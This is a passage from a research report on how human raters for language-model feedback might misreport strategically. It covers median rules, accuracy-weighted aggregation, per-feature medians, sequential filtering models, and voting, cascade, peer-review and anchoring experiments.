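A developer can get a guarantee that holds despite such reactions by changing both the rule and the procedure. Under an obviously strategyproof procedure, the worst result a rater could get by being honest is at least as good for him as the best he could get by lying. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) shows that, when preferences are single-peaked, only combinations of the minimum, the maximum and dictatorship allow this. For the minimum, the developer could start at 0 and raise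 the score step by step until a rater says to stop. A rater who wants a 6 loses nothing by waiting until the score reaches 6. But the harshest rater then always determines the score, which would suit a safety check better than a measure of average opinion.

### When the weaker guarantee is enough

The last rater's plan to punish an honest 6 by rating 8 is not very believable. She wants a median of 3, but rating 8 makes the median 8, while her honest rating would make it 6. If raters choose what is best for them when their turn comes, an early rater has little reason to fear such a threat.

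Schummer and Velez (2019) show in *Sequential Preference Revelation in Incomplete Information Settings* that honest reporting by everyone remains an equilibrium when people report in turn under any strategyproof rule. Other equilibria may exist, but if the outcome is the median rating, they all produce the same outcome as honest reporting when the order is fixed and no rater's private information rules out an ideal rating that another rater might have. If the order is random and the ratings are anonymous, all raters must also have the same set of possible ideal ratings.

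The theorem relies on a property of the median called non-bossiness, which means that a rater who cannot improve or worsen her own outcome by misreporting cannot affect anyone else's either. Some strategyproof rules lack this property. For example, in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, someone who is bound to lose can drop her bid to 0 at no cost to herself, which lowers the winner's price. An earlier bidder might then overbid to make her give up.

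The condition on private knowledge matters too. Schummer and Velez show this with examples about sharing out a scarce good, but it can also happen with a median. Suppose three raters' ideals are either 6, 6 and 0 or 5, 6 and 6. Everyone knows that these are the only possibilities, but the second rater does not know which is true. In one equilibrium, the first rater gives a 5 in both cases. If she gave a 6, the second would conclude that the ideals were 5, 6 and 6. He would expect the third rating to be a 6 as well, think that his own no longer mattered, and give a 0. If the ideals were in fact 6, 6 and 0, the median would then be 0. The first rater's 5 makes the median 5 in that case, although it would have been 6 if all three had been honest.

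This equilibrium is fragile, because the second rater has to be certain of a false belief and then tell a lie that gains him nothing. If he had any doubt, he would do better to give his honest 6. Schummer and Velez consider their condition harmless in many cases where people do not know one another, but not where two of them are known to be partners or rivals. The weaker guarantee is probably enough protection against deliberate strategy when a vendor hires strangers to score answers separately.

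A more likely problem is that earlier marks influence later raters' views. Suppose the first rater wants a 6, and two later raters who would have given a 5 each move a fifth of the way towards her mark. If she honestly gives a 6, they each give 5.2, which is also the median. If she gives a 10, they each give a 6, and the median is the 6 she wanted. Exaggerating works because the median limits only the direct effect of her mark on the result, not its effect on the other raters' marks. The later raters need not be strategic, since learning or anchoring would have the same effect.

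The guarantee also covers only one item at a time. Raters who score hundreds of answers together could benefit from carrying out a threat on one answer, even if it gives them a worse result there, so that colleagues take their next threat seriously. Researchers who model strategic raters disagree about whether taking medians still removes the reason to lie when reports feed into many rounds of training.

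## Theory: models of strategic raters in language-model training

Models of strategic raters in language-model training differ mainly in the raters' assumed goals. Hao and Duan (2024, and a longer paper in 2026) assume that raters want their reports to count as much as possible in later rounds. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters want the trained model to behave as they prefer. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, study a developer and a public that take turns filtering a model's outputs.

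| Model | What raters want | What they see before reporting | When they report | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and Duan | Weight in later rounds | No other report from the same round | All at once, every round | Honesty maximises a rater's expected weight |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | A trained model that suits them | No other rater's labels | All at once, one time only | A median-based method is nearly strategyproof under extra assumptions |
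| Falahati and colleagues | Outputs they like to survive | The public sees what is left after the developer's filter | In turn, over and over | The developer's favourites survive, and the public chooses among them |

In these models, no rater sees a colleague's label for an item before giving her own. But some of the proofs still hold for a rater who has seen other labels, and some show what she might gain from seeing them.

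### Earning weight by being right

In each round of Hao and Duan's model, every rater judges the same batch of response pairs. For each pair, she reports the probability that the first response is better. The system takes a weighted average of the reports and trains the language model on it. Later it finds out which response really was better, and records an outcome of 1 for the first or 0 for the second. It then updates each rater's weight:

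$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}}\left(1-\alpha \times \text{average of }(\text{report}-\text{outcome})^2\right).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly errors reduce a rater's weight. All the weights shrink, but those of accurate raters shrink more slowly, so their share of the total grows.

Squaring the error gives a rater who wants weight a reason to be honest. If she believes the first response is better with probability $q$ and reports $r$, her expected squared error is

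$$q(1-r)^2+(1-q)r^2=(r-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

Only $(r-q)^2$ depends on her report $r$, and it is zero when she reports $q$. If she is 70% sure, reporting 70% gives an expected error of 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30. This is a proper scoring rule, like the one in Camara and colleagues' bets, but the reward is influence instead of money.

A small change to the formula can break this property. Hedge, a standard algorithm for weighting experts, multiplies a rater's old weight by $e^{-\alpha \times \text{error}}$ instead. Hao and Duan (2026) prove that this rewards exaggeration. With $\alpha = 1$, a rater who is 70% sure does best to report about 81%. The incentive is much weaker when $\alpha$ is small. For five raters and 100 rounds, the recommended $\alpha$ under their theory is about 0.12, and the same rater's best report is then about 71%.

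Hao and Duan judge a rule by its regret, which is the system's total squared error minus that of the most accurate single rater, whom the developer can identify only afterwards. With $N$ raters and $T$ rounds, they prove that the regret of their rule is at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

Because this regret grows only with the square root of $T$, the regret per round falls towards zero. With the mean or the median, regret grows in proportion to $T$ in some constructed cases, so the regret per round does not fall towards zero. In these cases, one rater is always right and the others pull the result far from the truth. The argument is therefore about accuracy and would hold even if every rater were honest.

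The guarantee becomes useful only after many rounds. With five raters and 100 rounds, the bound allows a regret of 0.27 per round. A system that ignored its raters and always answered 50% would have an error of 0.25, so its regret could never be higher than that. At one round a week, 100 rounds take almost two years. But the rule may do much better than its bound. In a 2026 simulation with five raters, the most accurate rater's share of the weight rose from a fifth to over 90% within 500 rounds. When the system could ask only one rater per round, a modified rule gave the most accurate rater nearly 80% of the weight after 2,500 rounds.

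### Tests without human raters

In 2024, Hao and Duan tested their rule on a task of summarising Reddit posts, but they generated both the raters' preferences and the correct answers at random. Such a test can confirm the mathematics but not how people would respond to the rule.

The 2026 tests used real data from radio receivers, which took the place of human raters and estimated whether a licensed user was occupying each of four channels. Hao and Duan combined these estimates under several rules and used the results to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to answer "busy" or "idle". They ran 20 rounds, each with 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test questions. Their own rule had the highest win rate, and the median came second.

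The win rate counts the test questions that the trained model answered correctly and the original model got wrong. It does not subtract questions on which training replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so it may make training look more useful than it was.

Hedge performed even worse than the original GPT-2, which is hard to explain by the incentive to exaggerate alone. With five raters and 20 rounds, the recommended $\alpha$ is about 0.27, and at that value a rater who was 70% sure would report about 72%. The poor result probably has more to do with how Hao and Duan simulated misreporting than with how strongly Hedge encourages it.

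### When nobody can check the answer

Hao and Duan's rule works only if the system eventually learns the right answer. In 2024 they assumed it would learn this from customers' experience. In 2026 they turned to questions whose answers can be measured with instruments, such as whether a road was congested, and acknowledged that general crowdsourcing tasks have no such check.

Even if the check is wrong in up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, a rater's best report is within $\varepsilon$ of her honest one. For example, if the check is wrong 10% of the time, a rater who is 90% sure should report 82%. But the proof requires the check's errors to be independent of the raters' reports, and they probably would not be if a later rater who had seen the earlier reports did the checking.

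Without any check on the raters' reports, a system can try to estimate the right answers and the raters' reliability together. A common method, expectation-maximisation, infers the likely answers from the reports, gives more credit to raters who agreed with those answers, and repeats both steps. Hao and Duan prove that this method can reward a rater for siding with the majority.

Suppose two raters have chosen A, and the system starts by assuming that everyone is right 80% of the time. If a third rater also chooses A, the system puts the chance that she is right at 98%, compared with 20% if she chooses B. Neither figure depends on what she found, so a rater who wants her ratings to carry weight should choose A even if she is nearly certain of B.

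She has to know or guess that the others chose A, and she would know if their labels were visible. This result has the clearest implications for visible collection of any in Hao and Duan's paper. The problem resembles that of paying raters for agreement, but it can arise even if the developer never mentions agreement and only wants to identify the most reliable raters.

### Weight is not the same as influence

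Hao and Duan describe raters as wanting to pull the system towards their own preferences, but in their mathematics raters aim to maximise their total weight over all rounds. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real raters care about how the trained model behaves. A rater who cares about one particular answer may lose little by exaggerating under Hao and Duan's rule.

Suppose five raters have equal weight, and four of them report 50% on average for some pair. If the fifth is 70% sure, she can report 100%, which moves the average from 54% to 60%. If this is one of 50 pairs in the round and $\alpha$ is 0.12, she can expect to lose only about 0.02% of her weight by exaggerating. In the last round the loss doesn't affect her, because there are no later rounds in which to use the weight. The rule therefore discourages exaggerating about every pair much more strongly than exaggerating about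 a few pairs the rater cares about.

If raters saw one another's reports within a round, those reports would matter to each rater only as evidence, because her weight depends only on her own report and the outcome. We can infer that a rater who wants weight would still do best to report what she believes after seeing the others' reports.

She does have a reason to save effort. Suppose signals are right 80% of the time and the first rater reports 80% for A. A second rater who copies this has an expected squared error of 0.16. If she looks for herself, she will report either 94% or 50%, and her expected error falls to about 0.12. With $\alpha$ at 0.12, looking for a full round leaves her with only about half a percent more weight than copying would. Over 100 rounds, a rater who always copies ends up with about 40% less weight than if she had always looked. Whether that is enough to make her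 look depends on how much she values the weight.

As in a cascade, copied reports add no new evidence to the average. Rewarding accuracy does not prevent copying, because a rater who copies an accurate rater will also be accurate.

### Two arguments against the median

Hao and Duan's two papers give different reasons for rejecting the median. In 2024 they argued that it makes raters lie. In their version of the median rule, a rater whose report is not the median gets no weight for that item, so each rater wants her report to match the median. If four raters all report 20%, a fifth who believes 70% should report 20% too. The raters could settle on any number in this way, even one that none of them believes.

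This is consistent with the earlier result that the median is strategyproof for a single item, because that result applies to raters who want the outcome to be close to their own view. If that were the fifth rater's goal, she would have no reason to lie, since the median is 20% whether she reports 20% or 70%. In Hao and Duan's model, she lies because she wants the system to select her report, even if it no longer matches her view.

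The 2026 paper drops this argument and cites Moulin's theorem in the median's favour. Hao and Duan object instead that the median has high regret even when everyone is honest. If one of five raters is always right and the other four are always wrong, the median is always wrong, and the system never learns which rater is reliable. The paper's conclusion still lists the median among methods that are "not truthful", but its formal result about the median concerns only accuracy.

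The newer objection is sound when questions have a right answer and raters differ greatly in ability. It matters much less when raters are about equally reliable, and it has no clear meaning when they only differ in taste, since no rater is then the most accurate. So neither paper gives a developer who wants a typical opinion a strong reason to abandon the median. This leaves open whether the median removes every reason to lie over many rounds.

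### Raters who want to change the model

In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, each rater labels a fixed set of response pairs, and the developer trains a model once on all the labels. Raters care about the finished model's responses. Their preferences depend on features of a response, and the model's reward for a response is a weighted sum of those features.

An example in the paper's appendix shows how a rater can benefit from lying. Suppose responses are scored on detail and humour. Response A scores 0.5 on both, while B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on humour. One rater values only detail and the other only humour. If both raters report honestly, A has a total value of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and B has 0.75, so a system that maximises the total chooses A.

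The rater who values detail can get B, which she prefers, by pretending to dislike humour as much as she likes detail. Her reported value for A drops to 0, because its humour now cancels out its detail, while her value for B stays at 0.75. B then wins by 0.75 to 0.5. In a similar example, the same lie works against a method designed to maximise the value to the worst-off rater.

Preventing such lies can greatly reduce the raters' total satisfaction. In a group of ten, nine raters might love response Y and consider X worthless, while the tenth likes both but slightly prefers X. If the developer always follows the tenth rater, nobody has a reason to lie, but X gives the group about a tenth of the satisfaction that Y would. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that every strategyproof method does about this badly in some cases. With $k$ raters, it may achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible total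 satisfaction.

The proof uses a version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem that covers rules involving chance. When any preferences are possible, a strategyproof rule of this kind can only mix dictators with choices between two fixed options. A dictator may ignore what nearly everyone else wants, and both fixed options may be poor. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that a strategyproof method would usually lose so much.

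### A median for each feature

To avoid the worst case, Kleine Buening and colleagues add the assumption that the developer can change each feature of the model's behaviour without affecting the others. They then propose a method called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of feature weights that best fits a rater's labels.

The developer first estimates each rater's feature weights separately, with a margin of error. For each feature, he then takes the median weight across raters. Because the estimates are uncertain, many medians are possible, and he chooses the model with the best worst-case performance across them.

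Much of this result depends on the added assumption that features are independent. Under that assumption, the best model has as much as possible of any feature with a positive weight and as little as possible of any with a negative one, so only the sign of the median matters. With an odd number of raters and exact estimates, this amounts to a majority vote on whether the model should have more or less of each feature. In a majority vote between two options, no rater gains by voting for the one she likes less.

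The example with detail and humour violates this assumption because no available response has a lot of both. Real features may be linked in similar ways. For instance, an answer usually can't become more detailed without becoming longer, so a rater who loves detail might have a reason to misstate her view of length.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* applies a similar idea to individual choices. The paper assumes that the developer already has each rater's reported preferences, rather than having to estimate them from noisy labels. It proves that he can keep raters from gaining by lying if he holds a separate vote on each pair of responses that the deployed model will have to choose between. He can also pick one rater at random and follow her preferences. Both methods use a single set of reports, so neither involves raters who react to one another.

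Errors in the estimates make Kleine Buening and colleagues' method only approximately strategyproof. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most a rater can gain by lying is

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of labels per rater. The number $\kappa$ is small if the pairs she labelled are informative about every model the developer might train. It is not enough for them to be informative about the best model, because a lie could lead the developer to any of the others. Four times as many labels halve the possible gain.

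Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that the resulting model approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and labels increase. The number of labels per rater must grow too, because part of the possible loss grows with $k\sqrt{d/n}$. If the developer doubles the number of raters, each must label four times as many pairs to keep that part constant, for a total of eight times as many labels.

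This guarantee seems to need a further condition, because the proof assumes that the median of many raters' weights comes close to their mean. That may not be true if opinions are lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters give humour a weight of −1 and 40% give it +2. The mean is +0.2, so the group as a whole would benefit from more humour. But the median is −1, so the method would remove as much humour as possible, however many raters took part.

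### A rater who has seen the other labels

In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, strategic raters choose a false set of feature weights before any labels are drawn. The paper explicitly rules out changing individual labels afterwards, because that would confuse strategic lying with correcting random errors. A rater therefore cannot change her label on a pair after seeing a colleague's.

The limit on what a rater can gain holds whatever labels the others give. It therefore covers a last rater who reads all the other labels and then chooses one set of false weights to use throughout, but not one who lies about selected pairs, or an early rater who expects colleagues to react to her labels. The results for the median of numerical ratings also leave out such early raters.

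### Charging raters for their influence

Another way to encourage honesty is to charge raters for changing the result. Hao and Duan, like Kleine Buening and colleagues, cite payment-based designs from 2024, including one by Haoran Sun and colleagues for training with several reward models and one by Chanwoo Park and colleagues for raters with different preferences. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, such designs often extend the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss her report causes everyone else.

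Suppose a developer is choosing between models X and Y. One rater values X at 3 more than Y, and two others each value Y at 1 more than X. X wins, and the first rater pays 2, because the others together lose 2 by not getting Y. If she had valued X at only 1 more than Y, she could still have won by claiming 3, but she would have paid 2 for something worth 1 to her.

Unlike Hao and Duan's rule, these designs address raters who care about the trained model. But they require raters to put a price on a model's behaviour and developers to charge people they normally pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and Hao and Duan add that most such designs collect reports only once.

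If later raters could see earlier reports, an early rater might also misreport to influence them. Schummer and Velez's auction is a simple example, in which an early bidder may overbid to make a later one give up.

### A developer and a public who filter in turn

*The Alignment Game* models two parties who select training data in sequence, where the second sees the effects of the first party's selections. In each round, the developer selects some of the language model's outputs and retrains the model on them. The public then selects from the retrained model's outputs, for example by sharing or upvoting them, and its selections join the pool of training data. Each party is more likely to select outputs it prefers, according to the Bradley-Terry model. Their preferences never change, and over time the language model's own outputs make up nearly all the training data.

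Falahati and colleagues prove that if the two sides have any favourite outputs in common, only those survive in the long run. If they have none in common, the only outputs that survive are those the public likes best among the developer's favourites. They attribute this imbalance to the developer moving first. They also prove that whenever the two sides' favourites differ, no process of this kind can simultaneously keep both sides' separate favourites, treat the sides equally and give a result that does not depend on the initial model.

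Under these theorems, neither side has a reason to misreport if both care only about which outputs survive in the end. The developer is almost a dictator, so it always gets one of its favourites by being honest. The public has very little power and cannot save anything the developer has filtered out, so it does best to choose honestly among what is left. Honesty is therefore weakly dominant for both, meaning that no other strategy can do better, whatever the other side reports.

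The result depends on how strongly the public's selections affect the next round of training. If both filters apply in full every round and each side chooses from a very large pool, an output's share of the total grows in proportion to $e^{r_D+r_P}$ per round, where $r_D$ and $r_P$ are its rewards to the developer and the public. The outputs with the highest combined reward survive, and the order of filtering does not matter.

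For example, suppose the developer values X at 2 and Y at 1, while the public values X at 0 and Y at 3. By the theorem, X survives because it is the developer's favourite. But if both filters have full force, Y survives, because its combined reward is 4 and X's is 2. The developer could then make X survive by acting as though it were worth 6. Exaggeration helps here for the same reason as when raters' marks are averaged.

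The public in *The Alignment Game* sees which outputs remain, but not how the developer scored them. It learns nothing from the selection because its preferences are fixed. A human rater who received only answers approved by an earlier rater might reasonably take the approval as evidence of quality. She could also guess what the earlier rater wanted and adjust her own choices, which the public in the model never does.

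## Controlled experiments: voters, reviewers and annotators who see earlier judgements

Experiments can test whether, and why, real people adjust their reports to what earlier raters have said. This is easiest in the laboratory, where the experimenter draws each participant's evidence at random and sets their pay. The experimenter then knows what each participant ought to believe and which report would earn them the most, and so can tell a strategic report from a sincere one.

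### Three voters and two jars

Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *Efficiency, Equity, and Timing in Voting Mechanisms*, ran six sessions with a total of 69 students. For each committee of three, a computer chose one of two jars, one with six red balls and two blue, the other with six blue and two red. Each student privately saw the colour of one ball, which matched the jar's main colour 75% of the time, and could then vote for a jar or abstain. Each member earned 50 cents if the majority chose the right jar and 10 cents otherwise, with ties broken at random by the computer. Voting cost 2 cents in some rounds and 8 in others. In some rounds the members voted simultaneously, and in others they voted in turn and saw the earlier votes. Each student played 40 rounds, with new committees every round.

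The members of a committee all want the same result, so none has a reason to steer the others towards a jar she knows is wrong. Their strategic problem is deciding when to pay to vote. A rater faces a similar problem when deciding whether an answer is worth reading after colleagues have already judged it.

Suppose the members vote in turn and a vote costs 8 cents. If the first two abstain and the third votes, the committee is right 75% of the time. If the first member votes and the others respond as well as they can, it is right 84% of the time. That improvement is worth only 3.75 cents to her, so she should abstain. If a vote costs 2 cents, she should vote. The second member should then vote only if his ball contradicts her vote, and the third only if the first two voted for opposite sides.

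The next table compares this equilibrium with what the students did. It leaves out the very few votes that went against a student's own ball.

| Voter | What she saw before voting | Equilibrium | Abstained, vote costs 2 cents | Abstained, vote costs 8 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | Vote at 2 cents, abstain at 8 | 34% | 47% |
| Second | An abstention | Abstain | 39% | 51% |
| Second | A vote that matched her ball | Abstain | 72% | 87% |
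| Second | A vote that contradicted her ball | Vote | 41% | 69% |
| Third | Two abstentions | Vote | 31% | 33% |
| Third | Two votes that cancelled out | Vote | 29% | 43% |
| Third | One vote that contradicted her ball, one abstention | Abstain | 67% | 69% |
| Third | A result that a vote for her own colour could not change | Abstain | 98% | 93% |

### How far ahead they looked

The third voter does not need to predict what anyone else will do. When her vote could not change the winner, she almost always abstained and saved her money. After two abstentions, her vote raises the chance of a right decision from 50% to 75%, which is worth 10 cents to her, more than either price of voting. About a third of third voters still abstained in this situation. They abstained almost equally often whether voting would have left them 8 cents better off or only 2, which suggests that many of them weren't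 weighing the price against the benefit.

They also wasted votes. Suppose one earlier member has voted for the red jar, the other has abstained, and the third has seen a blue ball. The evidence for blue is then no stronger than the evidence for red, and a vote for blue only replaces a win for red with a coin toss. Third voters still paid to vote for blue in about 32% of such cases. They seem to have trusted their own ball more than another student's vote, although that student had almost certainly voted after seeing an equally reliable ball.

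A second voter has to predict one person and a first voter has to predict two. By our calculation from the published rates, third voters made the equilibrium choice about 80% of the time, second voters 58% and first voters 56%. A voter who tossed a coin to choose between abstaining and voting for her own colour would make the equilibrium choice 50% of the time.

This is only a rough measure of backward induction, because the third voter's decisions were often easy for other reasons. The first voters provide a better test. When a vote costs 8 cents, theory predicts that first voters will always abstain and that people who vote simultaneously will abstain 89% of the time. In the experiment, first voters abstained 47% of the time and simultaneous voters 68%. Voting first therefore reduced abstention, whereas the theory predicted an increase.

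Given how often later members actually voted, a first vote was worth a little over 2 cents to the person who cast it and cost her 8 cents. She might have had good reason to doubt that later members would vote, since third voters did not always do so when needed, but that doubt does not justify the expense.

Battaglini and colleagues also fitted a model in which people make a mistake less often the more money it would lose them. When votes were visible, about the same level of error accounted for behaviour at both voting prices by the last ten rounds. However, the model overestimates errors in easy situations. At a price of 2 cents, it predicts that a third voter will abstain 59% of the time when the jar she favours already leads by one vote. The students did so at least 94% of the time. Their choices were nearly perfect when they could work out what to do from the tally alone, but not much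 better than chance when they had to think about what others would do next.

This fits Meir and colleagues' objection that voters rarely carry out several steps of backward induction. It also makes the elaborate early misreports predicted by the theory of voting in turn look unlikely, at least among people who have had 20 rounds of practice and play for a few cents. A more realistic concern is a late rater who can tell from a running total which rating serves them best.

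### Did seeing the votes help?

Committees did no worse when members could see earlier votes. Battaglini and colleagues compared each committee's decision with the decision that all three balls together would support, and counted a tie as half right. When a vote cost 2 cents, committees scored 85% if members voted in turn and 80% if they voted simultaneously. At 8 cents, the scores were 77% and 73%. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own.

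At the lower price, committees of three that voted in turn also earned almost 6 cents more per decision, after paying for their votes, than those that voted simultaneously. This difference was statistically significant. At the higher price, the gain was about 3 cents and could easily be due to chance. *Efficiency, equity, and timing of voting mechanisms* (2007), the published version of the article, claims greater efficiency for visible voting only in some information environments.

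Later voters earned more than earlier ones. Third voters earned 0.77 cents more per decision than first voters when a vote cost 2 cents, and 1.9 cents more when it cost 8. All three members receive the same prize, so third voters earned more only because they paid for fewer votes. In AI feedback, the equivalent would be a later rater who earns the usual fee but reads less, even if she has no wish to influence the model.

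When members voted in turn, they voted against their own ball in only 27 of 1,860 decisions, including abstentions, and Battaglini and colleagues conclude that members rarely followed the crowd. But the design makes this a weak test, because a member who is persuaded by earlier votes can abstain, which is free and usually leaves the crowd's choice in place. A rater who must label every item cannot abstain, so if earlier labels persuaded her, the data would show another vote for the crowd's choice.

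### Changing only the pay

In Hung and Plott's *Information Cascades* (2001), each participant received a private signal about which of two states a random draw had selected. Participants then had to announce their decisions publicly, one at a time in random order, after hearing all earlier announcements. Hung and Plott varied what they paid participants for.

In an experiment by Hung and Plott, some participants earned money if their own announcement was right. Cascades formed, as they had in a 1997 experiment by Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt that used the same rule. Other participants in Hung and Plott's experiment earned money if the majority's decision was right, and cascades were much rarer. A third rule paid people more for agreeing with the majority than for being right, and substantial cascades formed.

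In theory, people who care about the group's decision may either ignore earlier choices or follow them. When Hung and Plott paid participants according to whether the majority was right, participants moved towards ignoring earlier choices, so their own choices revealed more of their evidence.

Some participants may have reasoned about being pivotal and announced the option they thought less likely, to help the group. Another possible explanation is that one person's mistake matters less when a majority decides everyone's pay, so participants may not have bothered to work out what the earlier announcements implied and just announced their own signals. A general preference for one's own signal can't explain the difference by itself, because people would have had that preference under the individual rule too.

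Hung and Plott had in mind proceedings that give people an incentive to conform to others' reports. Paying raters to match their colleagues' labels creates such an incentive, and the experiment supports the prediction that it encourages copying when the labels are visible. However, the task was an abstract guess about a random draw and took almost no effort. A rater who would have to read a long answer before disagreeing has a further reason to copy.

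Not all laboratory evidence suggests that people vote independently. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* compared mock juries that voted simultaneously with juries that voted in turn, under either majority or unanimity rule. According to Dekel and Piccione's theorem, the same voting strategies can be in equilibrium under either arrangement. But jurors who voted in turn were generally more likely to vote guilty, regardless of the rule or their own evidence. Wrongful convictions were extremely rare and occurred only when jurors voted in turn.

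Battaglini and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Rebecca Morton and Kenneth Williams in which later voters sometimes learned from early votes and made better-informed choices than people who voted simultaneously. So seeing earlier votes can make later voters better informed or simply more inclined towards one verdict. An experimenter can distinguish the two because she knows the correct answer, such as which jar she picked or whether the defendant in her mock trial is guilty, but nobody knows the correct answer for most preference labels.

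### Reviewers and the first word

Academic peer review resembles human feedback on AI outputs more closely than experiments with coloured balls do. Reviewers read a long text, score it and may then see their colleagues' scores. They also have reputations, some expertise and perhaps an interest in the outcome.

Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested whether the first person to speak sways a discussion. They ran the trial at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where reviewers first submit independent reviews of a paper, with scores from 1 to 6. Its authors reply, and the reviewers then read one another's reviews and discuss the paper online. A senior colleague, the area chair, oversees the discussion and takes part in the final decision.

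The trial covered 1,544 papers that looked likely to be borderline and on which reviewers disagreed. For a randomly chosen 755 of them, the organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the least favourable one to contribute. For the other 789 they reversed the order. Asking both of these reviewers in both groups was meant to keep the participants the same, so that only the order would differ. Nobody told the reviewers or area chairs about the experiment.

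The requests worked fairly well. The most favourable reviewer opened the discussion of 53% of papers in the first group and 9% in the second. When a reviewer opened the discussion, that reviewer's original score averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second.

The conference accepted 21% of papers in the first group and 25% of those in the second. Under the herding hypothesis, the first group should have done better, because the first speaker would have swayed the rest. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size (p = 0.12). The 95% confidence interval runs from an 8-point disadvantage for a favourable opening to a 1-point advantage. The requests changed who spoke first for fewer than half the papers, so the effect of actually changing the first speaker could be about twice as large. Even so, the trial makes it unlikely that having a supporter speak first gives a paper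 a large advantage.

Reviewers did influence one another, but they converged on the average of their initial opinions, regardless of who spoke first. Among those who spoke first, reviewers who had started out favourable lowered their scores slightly, by 0.10 points on average, and those who had started out unfavourable raised theirs by 0.20. Other reviewers moved in the opposite direction, so the mean score of all reviewers hardly changed. The typical spread between scores for the same paper shrank by about a fifth.

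By the time the discussion began, every reviewer had written a review and could read the others, so they learned little about their colleagues' scores from the opening message. The trial tested the effect of speaking order on people who had already committed to a view, which is quite different from showing a rater an earlier mark before she has formed a view. Stelmakh and colleagues mention the reviewers' prior commitment and the analytical nature of reviewing as possible reasons for the result.

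Stelmakh and colleagues also list ways the trial could have missed an effect. Area chairs later classed only 30% of the papers as borderline, though the discussion itself may have settled some doubtful cases. Someone who chooses to speak first may also be more persuasive than someone who is asked to by an organiser. They cite a 1992 experiment by Suzanne Weisband in which people chosen at random to speak first had much less influence than those who chose to. Unlike the ICML reviewers, however, her groups knew about the random choice.

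### Scores from colleagues who did not exist

In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited faculty members at seven American medical schools to score 47 research proposals. The abstract reports 247 reviewers and the main text 277. Reviewers first scored a proposal alone. An online system then showed them invented scores from anonymous "other reviewers" and let them change their own. The researchers randomly decided whether the invented scores were higher or lower than the reviewer's own and whether the supposed colleagues came from the reviewer's discipline. A control group went through the same steps without seeing any scores from others.

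Reviewers who saw the invented scores changed their own 47% of the time. They did not significantly favour scores from their own discipline. Women changed their scores 13% more often than men, and the most highly cited reviewers did so 24% less often than others.

The direction of the disagreement also mattered. Reviewers who had given a very good score lowered it 64% of the time, whereas those who had given a very bad score raised it only 24% of the time. Teplitskiy and colleagues think experts give a proposal's faults more weight than its merits, and warn that this could lead committees to choose safe projects.

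This asymmetry would matter more than the overall rate to a rater who wanted to exploit her colleagues' openness to influence. An early low mark would be more effective than an early high one, because it would pull down later high marks, whereas critics would tend to keep their marks low despite an early high one. This is an inference from scores at the two ends of the scale. Teplitskiy and colleagues did not test anyone who was trying to manipulate the result.

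Strategy could explain why reviewers kept low scores more often than high ones only if critics were much more strategic than supporters. A reviewer who wants a proposal to fail does best to keep a very bad score, even after learning that others like the proposal. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who wants a proposal to succeed should keep a very good score, but most did not.

Researchers also cannot observe exaggeration at the ends of the scale. A reviewer who has already given the lowest score cannot lower it after seeing her colleagues' higher scores. She can only keep it or move towards theirs, so any change she makes looks like learning, anchoring or conformity. To detect the strategic pattern described at the start of this report, a researcher would have to count how many reviewers with middling scores moved away from the others.

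Teplitskiy and colleagues awarded the money using only the initial scores, so that the invented scores shown to reviewers would not affect real research. Revised scores therefore had no effect on funding. The experiment measures how readily experts change a score when a system shows them others, but not how they would act if the last revision decided who got the grant.

### A reviewer's own first score

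People may also stick to the first score they gave. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) asked 108 doctoral students and researchers in computer science to review the same invented paper. Half saw an animated chart of its main results, in which the system's rating rose by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The other half saw only the first frame, which showed an improvement of 0.02 points. After this second group submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, showed them the working animation and invited them to revise.

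The invented fault was important because reviewers who blamed the paper's authors for the poor chart might have kept a low score as a penalty. Nobody in the story had done anything wrong, and everyone ended up with the same information.

| Average score | First score, frozen chart | Revised score | Score from those who saw the animation at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, out of 10 | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
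| Quality of evaluation, out of 4 | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

If reviewers anchor on their first score, their revised scores should stay below the control group's scores. Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of this. They measured the gap as the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer from the control group gave a higher score than a randomly chosen reviewer who had revised, with ties split evenly. A value of 50% means no gap. The estimates were 50% for the overall score and 49% for evaluation.

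The overall score is not a very demanding test. The measure was 59% for the unrevised scores, which is within the 95% confidence interval for the revised scores (40% to 61%), so reviewers may not have adjusted their overall scores at all. The evidence from the evaluation score is clearer. The frozen chart produced a value of 64%, and the upper limit of the interval after revision was 59%, so reviewers must have made up at least part of the difference.

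Only 15 of the 54 reviewers changed their overall score, but that doesn't necessarily mean the rest were stubborn, because the better chart made only a modest difference to people who saw it from the start. A low rate of revision isn't evidence of anchoring unless the researcher knows how many scores ought to have changed. Similarly, the 47% revision rate in the study of medical faculty doesn't by itself show undue influence, since some of those reviewers may have been right to change their minds.

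In a further comparison, reviewers with little confidence in their judgement showed possible signs of anchoring. Their revised scores averaged 5.62, against 6.15 for similar reviewers in the control group. But each group had only 13 such reviewers, and Liu and colleagues treat the comparison as a suggestion for later work.

### Why the three trials can all be right

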